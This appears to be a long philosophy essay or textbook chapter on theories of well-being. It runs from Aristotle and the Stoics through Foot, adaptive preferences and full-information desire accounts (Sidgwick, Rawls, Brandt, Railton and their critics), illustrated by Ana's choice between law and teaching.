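The test relies on what a person would choose, so a subjectivist could use it too, but Plato treats the choice as evidence of a good that doesn't depend on it. He says that anyone who chose differently would do so "from ignorance or some unfortunate necessity", which makes counterexamples too easy to dismiss. The result also depends on what sort of creature is choosing. Protarchus chooses as a human being, whereas an oyster would lose nothing by living like an oyster.

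### Aristotle on living well

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle admits that calling happiness the chief good is a platitude, and he looks for a more definite account in the function of a human being. The good of a flute-player or a sculptor seems to lie in doing his characteristic work well. Eyes, hands and feet have functions too, so Aristotle thinks it would be strange if a whole human being had none. He looks for this function in what is peculiar to human life. That rules out feeding and growing, which plants also do, and perceiving, which horses and oxen also do. What remains is an active life guided by reason. Doing anything well means doing it with the appropriate excellence, or virtue, so he concludes that the human good is "activity of soul in accordance with virtue", over a complete life.

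This argument has some well-known gaps. Carpenters have a function because other people want tables, and an eye has one because of what it does for the body, but a human being does not obviously serve anything in either way. Human beings are the only animals that cook or forge signatures, yet Aristotle does not say that their good lies in those activities. The most important gap is that someone can be good at something without having a life that is good *for* them. A fine flute-player may be poor and lonely. Aristotle's best answer is probably that flute-playing is only part of a man's life, so the rest can still go badly, whereas living well covers the whole of it. He also checks the argument separately by requiring happiness to make a life desirable and lacking in nothing. He says that nobody would call a virtuous man happy amid the greatest sufferings, "unless he were maintaining a thesis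 at all costs".

In Book III Aristotle considers what people wish for. If they always wish for what is good, a man who chooses badly does not really wish for what he chooses. If they wish only for what seems good to them, there is nothing anyone ought to wish for, and contrary things will seem good to different people. Hobbes accepted something close to this second result. Aristotle says instead that the true object of wish is the good, but that each person wishes for what appears good to him. What appears good to a good person really is good, much as wholesome food suits a healthy body, while a sick one needs something else or finds things bitter. He calls the good person the "norm and measure" of what is noble and pleasant.

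Aristotle calls the good person a "measure" because this person judges rightly and sees the truth, not because his wanting things makes them good. But if the only sign of a good person is that he wants good things, his wants cannot help anyone find out what is good, and Aristotle needs the function argument to break the circle. Aristotle also limits the role of reason, saying that people deliberate about means and not about ends, and that a student of ethics must already have good habits. The Stoics tried to explain how a person could start from appetites and reach the good by thinking.

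### The Stoic ascent

Zeno of Citium founded the Stoic school in Athens around 300 BC. Book III of Cicero's *De Finibus* (Loeb edition, 1931) presents the Stoic account of the good as a speech by the Roman senator Cato.

Cato argues that a newborn animal feels an attachment to itself and its own constitution, and an impulse to preserve them. His evidence is that infants want what is good for their health before they have felt any pleasure or pain. This is doubtful, since infants also want to swallow harmful things such as buttons, but he needs only the weaker claim that their earliest wants mostly serve the body. He adds that children enjoy working things out for themselves even when they gain nothing by it, so there is a natural impulse toward knowledge as well.

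Things that accord with nature, such as health and sound senses, therefore have a certain value, and creatures have reason to take them and reject their opposites. In Cato's account, a creature at first preserves itself, then keeps what suits it and pushes away what does not. Later it selects things deliberately, because doing so is appropriate, and this becomes a fixed habit. Finally the selecting becomes fully rational and consistent, and the good "properly so called" appears for the first time. The person notices the order and harmony in her own conduct, values it far more than the things she was selecting, and infers that her chief good lies in it. Cato compares her to someone who meets a stranger through a friend and becomes fonder of the stranger than of the friend.

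He also explains that people form notions from experience, by combining ideas, by analogy and by inference, and that they reach the notion of good by inference from the things that accord with nature. But the good differs in kind from those things, so no amount of health, for example, would add up to it. People recognise the good by its own character, just as they recognise honey as sweet by its own flavour and not by comparison with anything else.

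Something like this could happen to Ana. She might begin by liking particular pupils and a regular salary, learn to choose sensibly among such things, and one day find that she cares more about choosing well than about what she gets. The account is attractive because appetite supplies the materials and reason still arrives at a new end. Its weak point is the inference, because the story about the stranger explains how a person could come to love good conduct more than health but does not show that she is right to. Hume would say that she had simply acquired another passion.

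### Why the Stoics denied that health is good

The Stoics started from health but concluded that it is not strictly good. Cato argues that everything good deserves praise and everything praiseworthy is morally honourable, so only what is morally honourable is good. He also argues that pain cannot be evil, because a brave man despises pain and nobody can despise what he believes to be evil. Finally, he argues that happiness cannot depend on health or money, because a wise man must always be happy.

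The Stoic Zeno called health, wealth and freedom from pain *preferred*, meaning that they have some value and a sensible person selects them, but they are not parts of happiness. Another Stoic, Aristo, held that health and sickness make no difference at all. Cato objects that wisdom would then have nothing to choose between. He compares the wise man to an archer whose ultimate end is to do everything he can to aim straight. The archer tries to hit the target, but if a gust of wind carries the arrow away, he has still achieved his end.

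In Book IV of *On Ends* (*De Finibus*), Cicero replies to Cato in his own voice. He asks at what point the Stoics, who start from the same impulses as everyone else, suddenly discarded the body. Nature discards the blade of corn once the ear has grown, he says, but it adds reason to the human senses and body without discarding them. He imagines a vine that acquires the art of tending vines. It would value this art above its other parts but still want everything a vine needs. The Stoics said that a wise man would prefer virtue with an oil-flask to virtue alone, but would be no happier for having the flask. Cicero considers this claim laughable when applied to an oil-flask and useless to a man being tortured on the rack.

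He also complains that the Stoics have only changed the words. In another translation of Cicero's *De Finibus*, the things that Zeno calls "estimable" and worth choosing are just what the older school called goods. This conflicts with his main objection, because people who had only renamed the goods of the body would not have discarded them. The disagreement seems real, since the Stoics hold that a Stoic on the rack has lost nothing his happiness depends on, while a follower of Aristotle would say that he has lost a great deal.

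The archer is a better example than Cicero allows. A chess player has to try for checkmate even if he cares only about playing well, but checkmate is worth nothing outside the game. The Stoics, however, started from the claim that health has value for a living thing before it can reason. If Ana turns down a job that would ruin her lungs, the obvious explanation is that ruined lungs would make her life go worse. The critics' view is the more convincing account of what is good for a person.

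### Foot, Finnis and Dewey

Philippa Foot revived Aristotle's approach in *Natural Goodness* (2001). She starts with sentences about species, such as "Rabbits are herbivores" and "Cats have four legs". She calls these *Aristotelian categoricals*, a term she borrows from Michael Thompson (Levy 2009). The sentence about cats is still true if one cat has three legs, and it implies that this cat lacks something. For Foot, the feature must also play a part in the life of the species, so a patch of odd-coloured fur is not a defect. *Foot's Natural Goodness and the Good of Nature* quotes her definition of natural goodness, which makes it depend directly on an individual's relation to the "life form" of its species. She judges the human will in the same way. In her view, a wolf that eats from the kill without joining the hunt is defective, and so is a person who breaks promises lightly, because human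 beings need to be able to rely on one another. She bases her judgements of the will on facts about how human beings live and what they need.

Foot mainly explains what makes someone a good human being, which is not the same as what is good for that person. For example, she counts courage as an excellence, but it can get a soldier killed.

John Finnis, an Australian legal philosopher, by contrast denies in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980) that anyone works out what is good from facts about human nature. A child feels curious about something, and later sees that finding things out is worthwhile in general. Finnis regards this as an insight of practical reason, or reasoning about what to do, that needs no proof. His list of basic goods is life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion. He thinks anthropologists' reports that all societies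 value such things can remind people of what they already understand, but he does not treat them as premises.

He does defend the value of knowledge with an argument. A sceptic who seriously asserts that knowledge is not worth having presumably thinks this fact is worth knowing, which undermines the assertion. The argument works against some sceptics, but one who argues for a fee or for amusement has not conceded that knowledge is good in itself. Many readers who find friendship self-evidently good also do not find religion so, which is a problem for a method that relies on what people can see for themselves.

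The American pragmatist John Dewey wanted to apply practical skill to values, and had no interest in a fixed list of goods. In *The Construction of Good*, a chapter of his Gifford Lectures, he traces the belief in a higher realm to insecurity. People who could not control what happened to them turned to ritual and omens, and philosophy inherited from religion the division between this higher realm and ordinary practical skill. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* describes his view, a hungry newborn at first cries without any aim, and it acquires desires by noticing what its impulsive behaviour leads to. So desires already reflect some learning about consequences, and people can improve them by learning more.

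Dewey's *Theory of Valuation* (1939) distinguishes the *desired*, what someone happens to want, from the *desirable*, what she wants after examining where the desire came from and what acting on it would involve. He borrows a comic story by Charles Lamb in which villagers discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, and then keep burning down houses to get more. Their mistake is to value the pork without considering what they destroy to get it. Eames (1961), in *The Cognitive and the Noncognitive in Dewey's Theory of Valuation*, reports that Dewey treated valuation as a special case of his general method of inquiry. On this view, the evidence that a thing is desirable comes from what happens when people pursue it, including the effects on everything else they care about.

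Dewey's method explains much of what Ana did in the law office, but it has more trouble with the values she used to judge the results. The villagers stop burning houses because they want houses, and one could ask whether that want is any better than their want for pork. Dewey would say that they can examine the want for houses when it causes trouble, and that nobody examines everything at once. This is sensible advice about how to proceed, but a set of wants might survive such examination just because nobody had tried anything else.

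### Moore's question and natural selection

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore argued against every attempt to define "good". If "good" meant "natural", asking whether a natural thing is good would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. But the question is sensible, since disease is natural too. Moore thought the same kind of question would stay open whatever definition anyone proposed.

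Moore's argument counts against definitions of the word "good", but two different words can refer to the same thing. People could sensibly ask whether water was H₂O before chemists showed that it was. Foot gives a different reply, which goes back to Peter Geach's comparison of "good" with "big". A big mouse is a small animal, and it makes no sense to ask whether it is simply big. Foot thinks that "Is it good?" also needs a noun, as in "a good root" or "a good human being". Finnis, who never tried to derive goodness from nature, can agree with Moore, and Dewey treats the open question as the start of inquiry. Moore's argument doesn't help those who define the good by desire, because Ana can want something and still ask whether it is good.

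A more specific worry is that natural selection spread traits because they helped ancestors to leave descendants, whether or not they made those ancestors' lives go well. Selection has left people with a craving for sugar and, quite possibly, a readiness to fight strangers. If the function of a trait is whatever selection favoured it for, then the function of a human being seems to be to leave descendants.

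Foot replies that her sentences describe the part a feature plays in the life of a species now, not how it evolved. She also says that a person who chooses not to have children does not thereby choose badly, because human good is not the same as the good of plants and animals. This is surely right, but it raises the question of how she knows which natural facts matter. Scott Woodcock, whom Jordan discusses, poses a dilemma. Either Foot accepts whatever is natural for human beings, including things that are morally objectionable, or she relies on a standard that does not come from natural norms. Jordan grants that Foot's account ends up with a standard beyond what is empirically typical of human beings, but argues that this does it no serious harm. But then much of the judging depends on that further standard, and a survey of human nature could not settle it. Finnis faces the worry too, because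 selection may also have influenced what strikes people as self-evidently worthwhile.

### Understanding a good without caring for it

David Copp and David Sobel ask Foot why a man who knows everything friendship does for human beings, but doesn't want any friends, should especially care about being a good human being. Hlobil and Nieswandt illustrate the objection in *Foot without Achilles' Heel* by noting that someone can say without contradiction that all these land mines are defective and that this is how they should be. Meeting the standard for one's kind may therefore not matter at all.

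Hlobil and Nieswandt argue that the objection misreads Foot. If somebody helped me get a job, that is a reason to thank her, and I need no further reason. A philosopher may ask *why* her help is a reason, and in answer Foot mentions what human beings must do to get on well together. This explains why I have a reason to thank her, but it is not an extra motive that I must have. In the same way, a person can draw a valid conclusion without being able to prove that the inference is valid. So Foot never says that anyone must aim at being a good human being. If the man replies that he still doesn't care, she can say that he is irrational, and that she never promised to find something that would move him.

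This answers Copp and Sobel well, but it leaves another question. John McDowell, a philosopher sympathetic to Aristotle, imagines a wolf that acquires reason. It can see that wolves need to hunt in packs and still wonder why it should hunt, when it could stay back and still share the kill. McDowell thinks that reason lets people step back from their nature in the same way. Hlobil and Nieswandt say that their distinction also answers this worry. That is less convincing, because the wolf is asking why facts about its species should settle what counts as a reason, and explaining how they would do so does not answer that question. Levy also denies that natural goodness can be the foundation of practical rationality.

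Friendship could be good *for* the man without giving him a reason that would convince him, just as a vaccination protects a child who hates needles. The comparison fits friendship less well than health, though, because a friend he cares nothing about is hardly a friend, and much of what people mean by the good of friendship would be missing. Natural goods therefore differ in how much they depend on a person's attitude, so someone can hold that vitamins are good for people whatever their attitude without holding the same about friendship or chess.

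### Wants that fit poor circumstances

People who have very little often stop wanting more. The philosopher Jon Elster made this a topic of its own in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls the fox's new attitude an *adaptive preference*. It formed through a process the fox did not notice or control, unlike the attitude of someone who deliberately trains herself to want what she can have.

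The economist Amartya Sen saw that this was a serious problem for any theory that measures how well people are doing by their wants or satisfaction. He cites a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which nearly half the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5 per cent of the widows did. Sen's explanation was that the widows had learned to expect little and not to complain, rather than that they were healthier. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh who lacked enough food and a reliable supply of clean water. Until a government programme reached their village, they apparently did not regard their condition as unhealthy or unjust.

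Cases like these count strongly against the plain desire theory. If a woman's good consists in getting what she wants, an official could improve her life as much by persuading her to want less food as by giving her more. Natural goods explain what is wrong with this, since a hungry woman's body is in poor condition whatever she has learned to expect. Nussbaum's list of central human capabilities includes health, education and affiliation with other people. She asks governments to secure people's opportunity for these things without forcing them on anyone, so a person with plenty of food remains free to fast.

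Adaptation alone does not show that a preference is bad. Someone who loses the use of her legs and comes to love the piano has also changed her wants to fit her circumstances, and it would be foolish to tell her she only thinks she is happy. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has warned against dismissing what disabled people say about their own lives like this. To tell a harmful adaptation from a sensible one, an observer needs some view of what is good, and if that view is wrong he will override people who understand their lives better than he does.

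Serene Khader, another American philosopher, accepts the need for such a view in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), but she thinks that outsiders misuse the idea. A woman who eats last and least may be making the best choice open to her because she knows that her husband's family would throw her out if she asked for more. She may not believe that she deserves less. Uma Narayan had described women in Old Delhi who dislike some of the effects of veiling but still value the standing it gives them. None of these women needs anyone to correct her values, although the woman who eats last might well need money of her own.

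Khader counts a preference as wrongly adaptive only if it conflicts with a basic level of flourishing, it formed under conditions that make flourishing difficult, and the person would probably give it up under better conditions. She does not infer that people with such preferences cannot think for themselves, and she asks development workers to find out with them what they want and why before trying to change anything. Her third condition uses what people would prefer in better circumstances to check what others believe is good for them. Full-information accounts go further and make people's informed preferences the standard for what is good for them.

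## Is a person's good what she would want if fully informed?

Sidgwick developed an account of this kind in the *Methods of Ethics*, but then preferred something else. He starts from Hobbes's definition that a man's good is whatever he desires, and corrects it one counterexample at a time. To keep the question simple, he considers only what a man wants for its own sake and for himself.

### Champagne, ashes and the contented pig

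People often want what they know is bad for them on the whole. Sidgwick mentions a man who wants champagne that is sure to disagree with him, and one who wants revenge when his true interest lies in making peace. He thinks Hobbes can account for these cases just by separating the thing desired from its consequences. The pleasure of the champagne may be good as far as it goes, and the bad part is the illness afterwards, which the drinker foresees but does not yet feel.

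This does not help when a man gets what he wanted and finds it a "Dead Sea apple", a fruit that turns to ashes in the mouth. The strength of a desire is also a poor guide to value. A prudent man learns not to long for fine weather or great wealth, since he can't get them by trying, but he doesn't think them any less good. So Sidgwick replaces the desired with the *desirable*, which is what a person would desire if he thought he could get it by his own action and had a perfect forecast of what having it would be like. The forecast must be "emotional as well as intellectual". A man who merely knows that fame would bore him may still want it until he can feel in advance how dull it would be.

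This deals with the case of the ashes but not that of the champagne, which tastes just as the drinker imagines. To judge whether drinking it is good for him *on the whole*, he must also foresee the illness it will cause. Sidgwick therefore considers the view that a man's good on the whole is what he would seek if he foresaw and adequately imagined all the consequences of seeking it.

Sidgwick finds this insufficient too, because some choices change what a person wants. A man might slide into a life of eating and dozing that slowly removes his wish for anything else, never regret it, and die content. Sidgwick says that people think it all the worse for a man if he is never roused from such a condition and lives out "the life of a contented pig". So a lack of regret doesn't prove that he chose well. Sidgwick instead defines a man's good on the whole as what he would *now* desire and seek if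 he accurately foresaw, and adequately imagined, the consequences of *all* the courses open to him. Under this definition, the man compares the pig's life with the other lives open to him, using the desires he has before the pig's life changes them.

Because this foresight formula defines a man's good by what he would want now, it protects him only from what he might become, not from what he already is. If he has lived like a pig for twenty years, he may want to stay as he is even with a perfect view of the alternatives, and under the formula staying would then be his good.

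### What harmony with reason adds

Sidgwick admits that the formula is too elaborate to be what people ordinarily mean by "good on the whole", but he finds it intelligible and admissible. The formula refers only to actual or hypothetical facts about what somebody would want. It contains no separate judgement of value and no "dictate of Reason", so Hume could have accepted it without giving reason any new authority.

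Sidgwick nevertheless thinks common sense is closer to Butler's view that the calm desire for one's good on the whole has authority over other desires. He proposes that a person's ultimate good is what she would in practice desire if her desires were in harmony with reason and she had only her own existence to consider.

The difference shows in a man who imagines tomorrow's sickness as vividly as tonight's champagne but cares less about it because it is tomorrow's. The foresight formula implies that drinking is good for him, since he would choose it even with full foresight. Sidgwick holds that rational conduct requires equal regard for all the moments of one's conscious life. The man's desires are therefore out of harmony with reason, and the champagne is bad for him. A defender of the foresight formula could reply that someone who cares less about tomorrow hasn't "adequately" imagined it,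 but then "adequately" includes the equal regard that Sidgwick treats as a requirement of reason.

Sidgwick's preferred definition also explains why a man *ought* to resist the champagne, which a prediction about his desires does not. The drawback is that "good" no longer reduces to psychology. Anyone who adopts it has to say what reason requires of desires, and Sidgwick says little about that here beyond equal regard for different times.

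### Rawls on plans of life

In *A Theory of Justice* (first published in 1971), John Rawls (1999) applied the foresight formula to whole plans of life. In his account, a person first discards any plan that breaks the principles of rational choice, such as one that uses less effective means to the same ends. Several plans usually remain that those principles do not rank. Her good is set by the one she would choose with *deliberative rationality*, that is, if she knew all the relevant facts, made no errors of reasoning, and had considered what it would be like to carry out each plan. No rule can make this choice for her, so she has to judge how much she wants what each plan offers.

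Rawls describes some ways of making this judgement. She can ask where a desire came from, since some aversions date from a childhood accident and some cravings from a period of deprivation. She should keep her options open until she has a clear view of the facts. She must not give a year of her life less weight merely because it is far in the future. This last rule restores part of what Sidgwick wanted from harmony with reason, and the short-sighted drinker fails Rawls's test by breaking it.

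Rawls also points out that a person who chooses an occupation chooses many of her future desires. After ten years of teaching, Ana would care about what teachers care about, and after ten years of law, she would care about what lawyers care about, so she might not regret either choice. Like Sidgwick, Rawls denies that this lack of regret would make both choices right, because there may have been another plan she would have found much better had she considered it.

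He does not expect anyone to spend her life deliberating. It is rational to stop when further thought is not worth the trouble, and a lucky person might find the right plan by impulse. If someone does the best she can with the information she has, her plan is *subjectively* rational, and she has no cause to blame herself if it turns out badly. The *objectively* rational plan is the one she would adopt with full information, and that plan determines her real good.

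### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Rawls credits his remarks about the origins of desires to Richard Brandt, who made them the centre of his own theory. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt holds that a desire is rational if it would survive *cognitive psychotherapy*, in which a person repeatedly brings relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. Velleman (1988) explains that she must consider all the available relevant information, but not everything there is to know. Brandt calls the process "value-free reflection" because nobody tells her what is worth wanting.

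The repetition matters because people acquire many of their desires by association. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* describes the therapy as an attempt to modify childhood associations, which form when two things occur together or when a response to one thing spreads to others like it. For example, a boy whom one large dog has frightened may grow up avoiding all dogs. He knows that most dogs are harmless, but this doesn't help until he has called it clearly to mind many times when meeting one. If his aversion would then fade, Brandt counts it as irrational, although the boy never had a false belief about dogs. Hume's test would not count it as irrational, because it covers only false judgements.

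*Brandt's Instrumentalism* objects that the therapy separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, rather than rational desires from irrational ones. The boy's fear wears off through a causal process, much as it might if he took a pill. The paper also distinguishes two interpretations of why surviving the therapy should count in a desire's favour. On the "democratic" interpretation, any desire that survives is rational for that reason alone, whatever caused it to survive. On the "elite" interpretation, the therapy only reveals which desires were already rational. Brandt seems to need the democratic interpretation, since the elite one requires some other standard of what is rational. But an alcoholic's craving may survive any number of vivid reminders about his liver, and on the democratic interpretation it would then be rational simply because it persisted.

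### From "what I would want" to "what I would want myself to want"

Sidgwick, Rawls and Brandt consider what a person would want if she knew more. But learning a great deal would change her, and some of her new wants might suit only the person she had become. In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) describes an uneducated labourer whose fully informed self has learned mathematics and discovered the joy of proving theorems. This self's desire to tackle a hard problem has little to do with what would be good for the labourer.

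The opposite can also happen, because some things are good for a person only while she is ignorant. Ana's weeks in the law office were good for her because of what she learned there. A fully informed Ana would have had nothing to learn, so she would not have wanted to go. Philosophers call it the *conditional fallacy* to define a fact about a person by what would be true under imagined conditions, when those conditions would themselves change the fact.

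Peter Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, designed his account to avoid the problem. He starts with an actual person, A, and imagines a version of him, A+, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, knows everything about his own body, mind, history and circumstances and the laws that govern them, and makes no mistakes in choosing means to his ends. A+ says what he would want his ordinary self to want, or to seek, if he were to find himself in A's actual condition, rather than what he wants for himself as A+. Philosophers often call A+ an *ideal adviser*. Railton points out that A+ presumably wants no more information for himself, since he has it all, but could still want A to seek some.

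In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk. He is dehydrated but doesn't know it, and milk, which is hard to digest, would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of Lonnie, knows that clear liquids would soon help and how distasteful Lonnie would find them. He would want himself, in Lonnie's place, to drink the clear liquids, so they are good for Lonnie and the milk is not.

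Railton insists that facts about Lonnie's body and surroundings make the liquids good for him, and that Lonnie-Plus's wishes are a response to those facts. In the same way, an ideally informed physicist would put the chance of a certain radioactive decay at one fifth because it is one fifth. Lonnie-Plus therefore seems to discover what is good for Lonnie rather than decide it. But Railton counts those facts as an interest of Lonnie's only because a fully informed Lonnie would respond to them in this way. If full information had led him to want milk for himself, milk would have been good for him. Railton also accepts that some people might need rather unappealing things to flourish. His account is therefore still a form of subjectivism, though it ties a person's good closely to what that person is actually like.

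Nobody can consult Lonnie-Plus, but Railton thinks that people learn through trial and error roughly what their fully informed selves would advise. Lonnie drinks the milk and feels worse. Later he happens to see a sign for 7-Up, drinks several bottles, and feels better the next morning. After a few more trips he starts to want clear drinks whenever he feels like this, perhaps without knowing why. Railton admits that this process is unreliable, and a person can live a normal life without noticing some of his most important interests. It works best when the bad result follows quickly, so it helps more with choosing a drink than with choosing a career.

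### Does the adviser solve the problem?

Shemmer objects that Railton never says what standard the adviser should use. If John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, he wants it for his own sake, so his wish doesn't show what is good for the neighbour. An adviser's wishes might be just as selfish. Railton could require the adviser to be benevolent, but a benevolent person is one who wants what is good for somebody, so the definition would be circular. The comparison with John isn't entirely fair, because Railton's adviser considers what he would want if he *found himself* in the other person's place, and John does not expect to become his neighbour.

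*Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), a blog post, describes a different difficulty that this feature creates. Suppose that A's strongest desire is never to decline mentally, and that he would rather die than become stupider than he was before. A+ may well share this desire. But for A+, ending up in A's condition would be a catastrophic decline, so he would want to die. The account then implies that death would be good for A, even though A is as clever as he ever was, so the conditional fallacy recurs in a new place.

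The post offers two repairs. The first is to fix what the desire refers to, so that A+ wants only to be no stupider than A actually is. In the second, which the author prefers, A+ supposes that he is in A's condition and always has been, but still uses his superior knowledge to work out what would be best. He might think that a subject is fascinating and that, supposing he has never heard of it, he should take a course. This seems to work, and it also helps with Shemmer's worry about selfishness, because A+ is planning a life he supposes to be his own.

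Shemmer's main argument concerns how the actual person could come to share the adviser's wishes. If the adviser just wants Ana to have a new desire that nothing in her history explains, Shemmer thinks the adviser is wishing a psychological rift on her. If he imagines that she has all his knowledge, her good becomes the same as his, and the problem of the labourer and his theorems returns. Shemmer concludes that the adviser can reasonably want Ana to have a desire only if she could rationally adopt it on learning of his wish. Somebody she trusts must be able, at least in principle, to see the justification for adopting it, which has to start from what she already wants, or should want, and use evidence that other people can check.

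The man with petrol in his glass passes this test easily, because anyone could check the glass and he wants to live. But Shemmer also imagines a man in the mood for an action film who goes to the latest Bond film and hates it, although it is a good action film. His informed self knows that he would have had a great time at a drama. No evidence available beforehand could have justified advising him to see the drama, so on Shemmer's reading it was not good for him, though almost everyone would say that it was. Shemmer thinks that people must give up either that intuition or the account.

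The requirement that the man could accept the advice makes sense for real advisers, but Lonnie-Plus never speaks to Lonnie, and clear liquids would help Lonnie even if nobody could convince him of it. Shemmer answers that because Railton defines a person's good by the adviser's wishes, those wishes have to make sense without appeal to what is good for the person. That is right, but the man presumably went to the cinema to enjoy himself, and his adviser knows which film he would enjoy. Shemmer rules this reason out as circular because desire theories are supposed to explain what pleasure is. But Railton doesn't claim to explain that in *Moral Realism*. He treats pleasure and satisfaction as ordinary psychological states that help to explain how people's wants change, so he can let the adviser take them into account.

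Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, makes a related point about things that are good in themselves. David, who is miserable in a foreign country, wants to turn on the radio and doesn't know that there is a music festival near his apartment. Zhuang argues that if the festival is good for him because he already loves music, then his good depends on his state of mind and is not the objective fact Railton wanted. If it is good because an idealised David would come to love music, the actual David, who may feel nothing for it, has no reason to go. Railton can accept that David's good depends on his state of mind, since he denies only that it depends on what anyone *thinks* it is. The idealised David, as adviser, should disregard his own new love of music and consider whether the actual David would enjoy the festival as he is now.

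### Ana's results

In the simplest version of Ana's story, all these accounts favour teaching. Small changes to the story make them disagree.

Suppose her parents praised her whenever she argued well at dinner, and law has seemed glamorous to her ever since. Brandt would call her desire for law irrational if the glamour would wear off once she had reminded herself often enough that they would be just as proud of a teacher. Sidgwick's foresight formula requires a complete view of where each career leads, but not these repeated reminders. The glamour might survive such a view, and law would then be her good under his formula.

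Or suppose Ana is still undecided and could spend another month in the law office. If she already foresaw everything, she would have no use for the month. Ana-Plus doesn't need it either, but she knows the actual Ana learns best by watching people work, so she may well want Ana to go. Railton's account gives the better answer here.

Railton's account does less well if Ana is impatient. Law might bring her five exciting years and then thirty exhausting ones, and she might care very little about anything more than five years away. She could then foresee all thirty years in detail and still choose law, so by the foresight formula law is her good. Brandt has to agree if her impatience would survive his therapy. Sidgwick's harmony with reason and Rawls's rule about distant years both count against law. Railton gives Ana-Plus knowledge, imagination and skill in choosing means, but he doesn't require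 her to care equally about every part of her life. Ana-Plus may therefore be as impatient as Ana and recommend law, and at fifty Ana could fairly ask why she should have taken that advice.

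## Why should the wishes of a fully informed self carry authority?

Ana at fifty can complain about the advice of Ana-Plus, her fully informed self, only if such a self could have existed. Between 1988 and 1995 David Velleman, David Sobel, Connie Rosati and Don Loeb each published an article criticising full-information accounts, largely because they did not see how anyone could perfectly foresee all the lives open to her. Even if someone could, an ordinary person might still ask why she should defer to the wishes of her fully informed self.

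### One mind and many lives

Besides reading about law and teaching, Ana-Plus has to know what each life would feel like to the person living it, because Sidgwick wanted the forecast to be emotional as well as intellectual. *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati, 1995) describes the ideal as a "birds-eye point of view" that would include every point of view Ana would have in her different possible lives.

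*Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel 1994) considers two ways Ana-Plus might learn what each life is like. She might go through the lives one after another, but then each life would change how she experienced the next. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) recalls his example of a first kiss. To choose among all the first kisses she might have, a person would need to know what each would be like *as a first kiss*, but after one of them the rest are no longer first. Similarly, Ana's first morning in front of a class would be frightening, but not if she had already spent thirty years cross-examining witnesses. If she went through the lives in a different order, she would just get different ones wrong.

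Ana-Plus might instead forget each life before starting the next, so that she meets every life fresh, and get all her memories back at the end. But she has to compare the lives after the memories return, when she remembers hundreds of them. She may then think her terror in the classroom was silly, as adults think of their childhood fear of the dark. Her ranking might depend on which memories came back first, or change after a week. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's diagnosis that the limitations the account removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" as we do. Ana, for example, treasures a free Saturday partly because she gets so few.

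Rosati adds a difficulty about personality. Norlin (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, a review with the same title as her article, explains it by contrast with choosing ice cream. Someone who tries liquorice and then peach has the same tastes throughout, so she can compare the flavours. A woman choosing between living attentively toward other people and being resolutely obtuse is deciding whether to develop certain feelings or stifle them. She needs those feelings to appreciate the attentive life fully, and probably has to lack them to appreciate the obtuse one. Rosati thinks that an adviser who could manage both would be so changeable that she had no personality left with which to prefer either.

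Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. That is fair up to a point. A woman who was painfully shy at fifteen and is at ease at forty can remember both well enough to say which she prefers. But that is her answer at forty, and she might have answered differently at fifteen. A defender of the account could answer that Ana-Plus need not exist, just as physicists can work out how a ball would roll on a frictionless surface. But physicists can do this because the laws of motion settle the answer. Something would also have to settle the standpoint from which Ana-Plus ranks the lives, and more information does not do that.

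An informed-desire account is easier to defend if it requires less of the adviser. Sobel points out that Lewis required only perfectly accurate powers of imagination, and Williams only freedom from false belief. An adviser of Lewis's kind might imagine a first kiss as a first kiss, roughly as a novelist does, without having lived through the others. Philosophers dispute whether anyone can know what some experiences are like before having them, but the idea is not obviously contradictory. In 2009 Sobel still thought informed-desire accounts the most plausible available, though he admitted that he had not answered some serious criticisms of them.

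### Velleman on how to present a fact

Brandt asked people to bring the relevant information to mind as vividly as possible. Velleman objected that people can represent the same fact in many ways, and that different representations move them differently.

Suppose the lawyers in Ana's town work seventy hours a week. She could learn this from a table of figures, a calendar with nearly every evening crossed out, or a recording of a lawyer's son asking when his mother will be home. All three are accurate, but Ana might shrug at the figures and find the recording unbearable. If her fully informed self would want to practice law after reading the table but to teach after hearing the boy, the question of what she would want "if fully informed" has no answer until we specify how she is informed.

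Brandt's requirement that information be vivid seems to favour the recording, but an equally vivid recording could show a client crying with relief when her lawyer wins. Ana-Plus could study every accurate representation of every fact, but she would have to study them in some order, and the last might influence her most.

A better reply uses Sidgwick's perfect forecast. If the point is to know what a life would be like, the right representation is the one closest to the experience of living it. This gives a reasonable standard for exhaustion, boredom and pride. It doesn't help with risk, or with things Ana cares about but would never experience, such as how her pupils get on after they leave school. A one-in-twenty chance of losing a job is the same fact as a nineteen-in-twenty chance of keeping it, and because a chance doesn't feel like anything, neither description is closer to experience.

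Velleman's objection does not apply in many cases. For example, no accurate description of a glass of petrol would make a thirsty man want to drink it. The objection is strongest when someone is nearly undecided, because a small difference in how the facts are presented can then change what she wants.

### Whether the adviser speaks for Ana

Even if Ana-Plus can exist and has made up her mind, Rosati argues that Ana may have no reason to care what she wants. A person's good has to connect with what that person cares about, and full information could change someone so much that her wishes no longer do. Norlin illustrates this with a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser cannot fully grasp the discomfort this causes without feeling for the friends, so the adviser needs empathy that the woman lacks. The adviser may then want her to stop, but the woman may not care. Likewise,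 a man who hates chocolate would see no reason to order chocolate pie because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of himself wanted him to.

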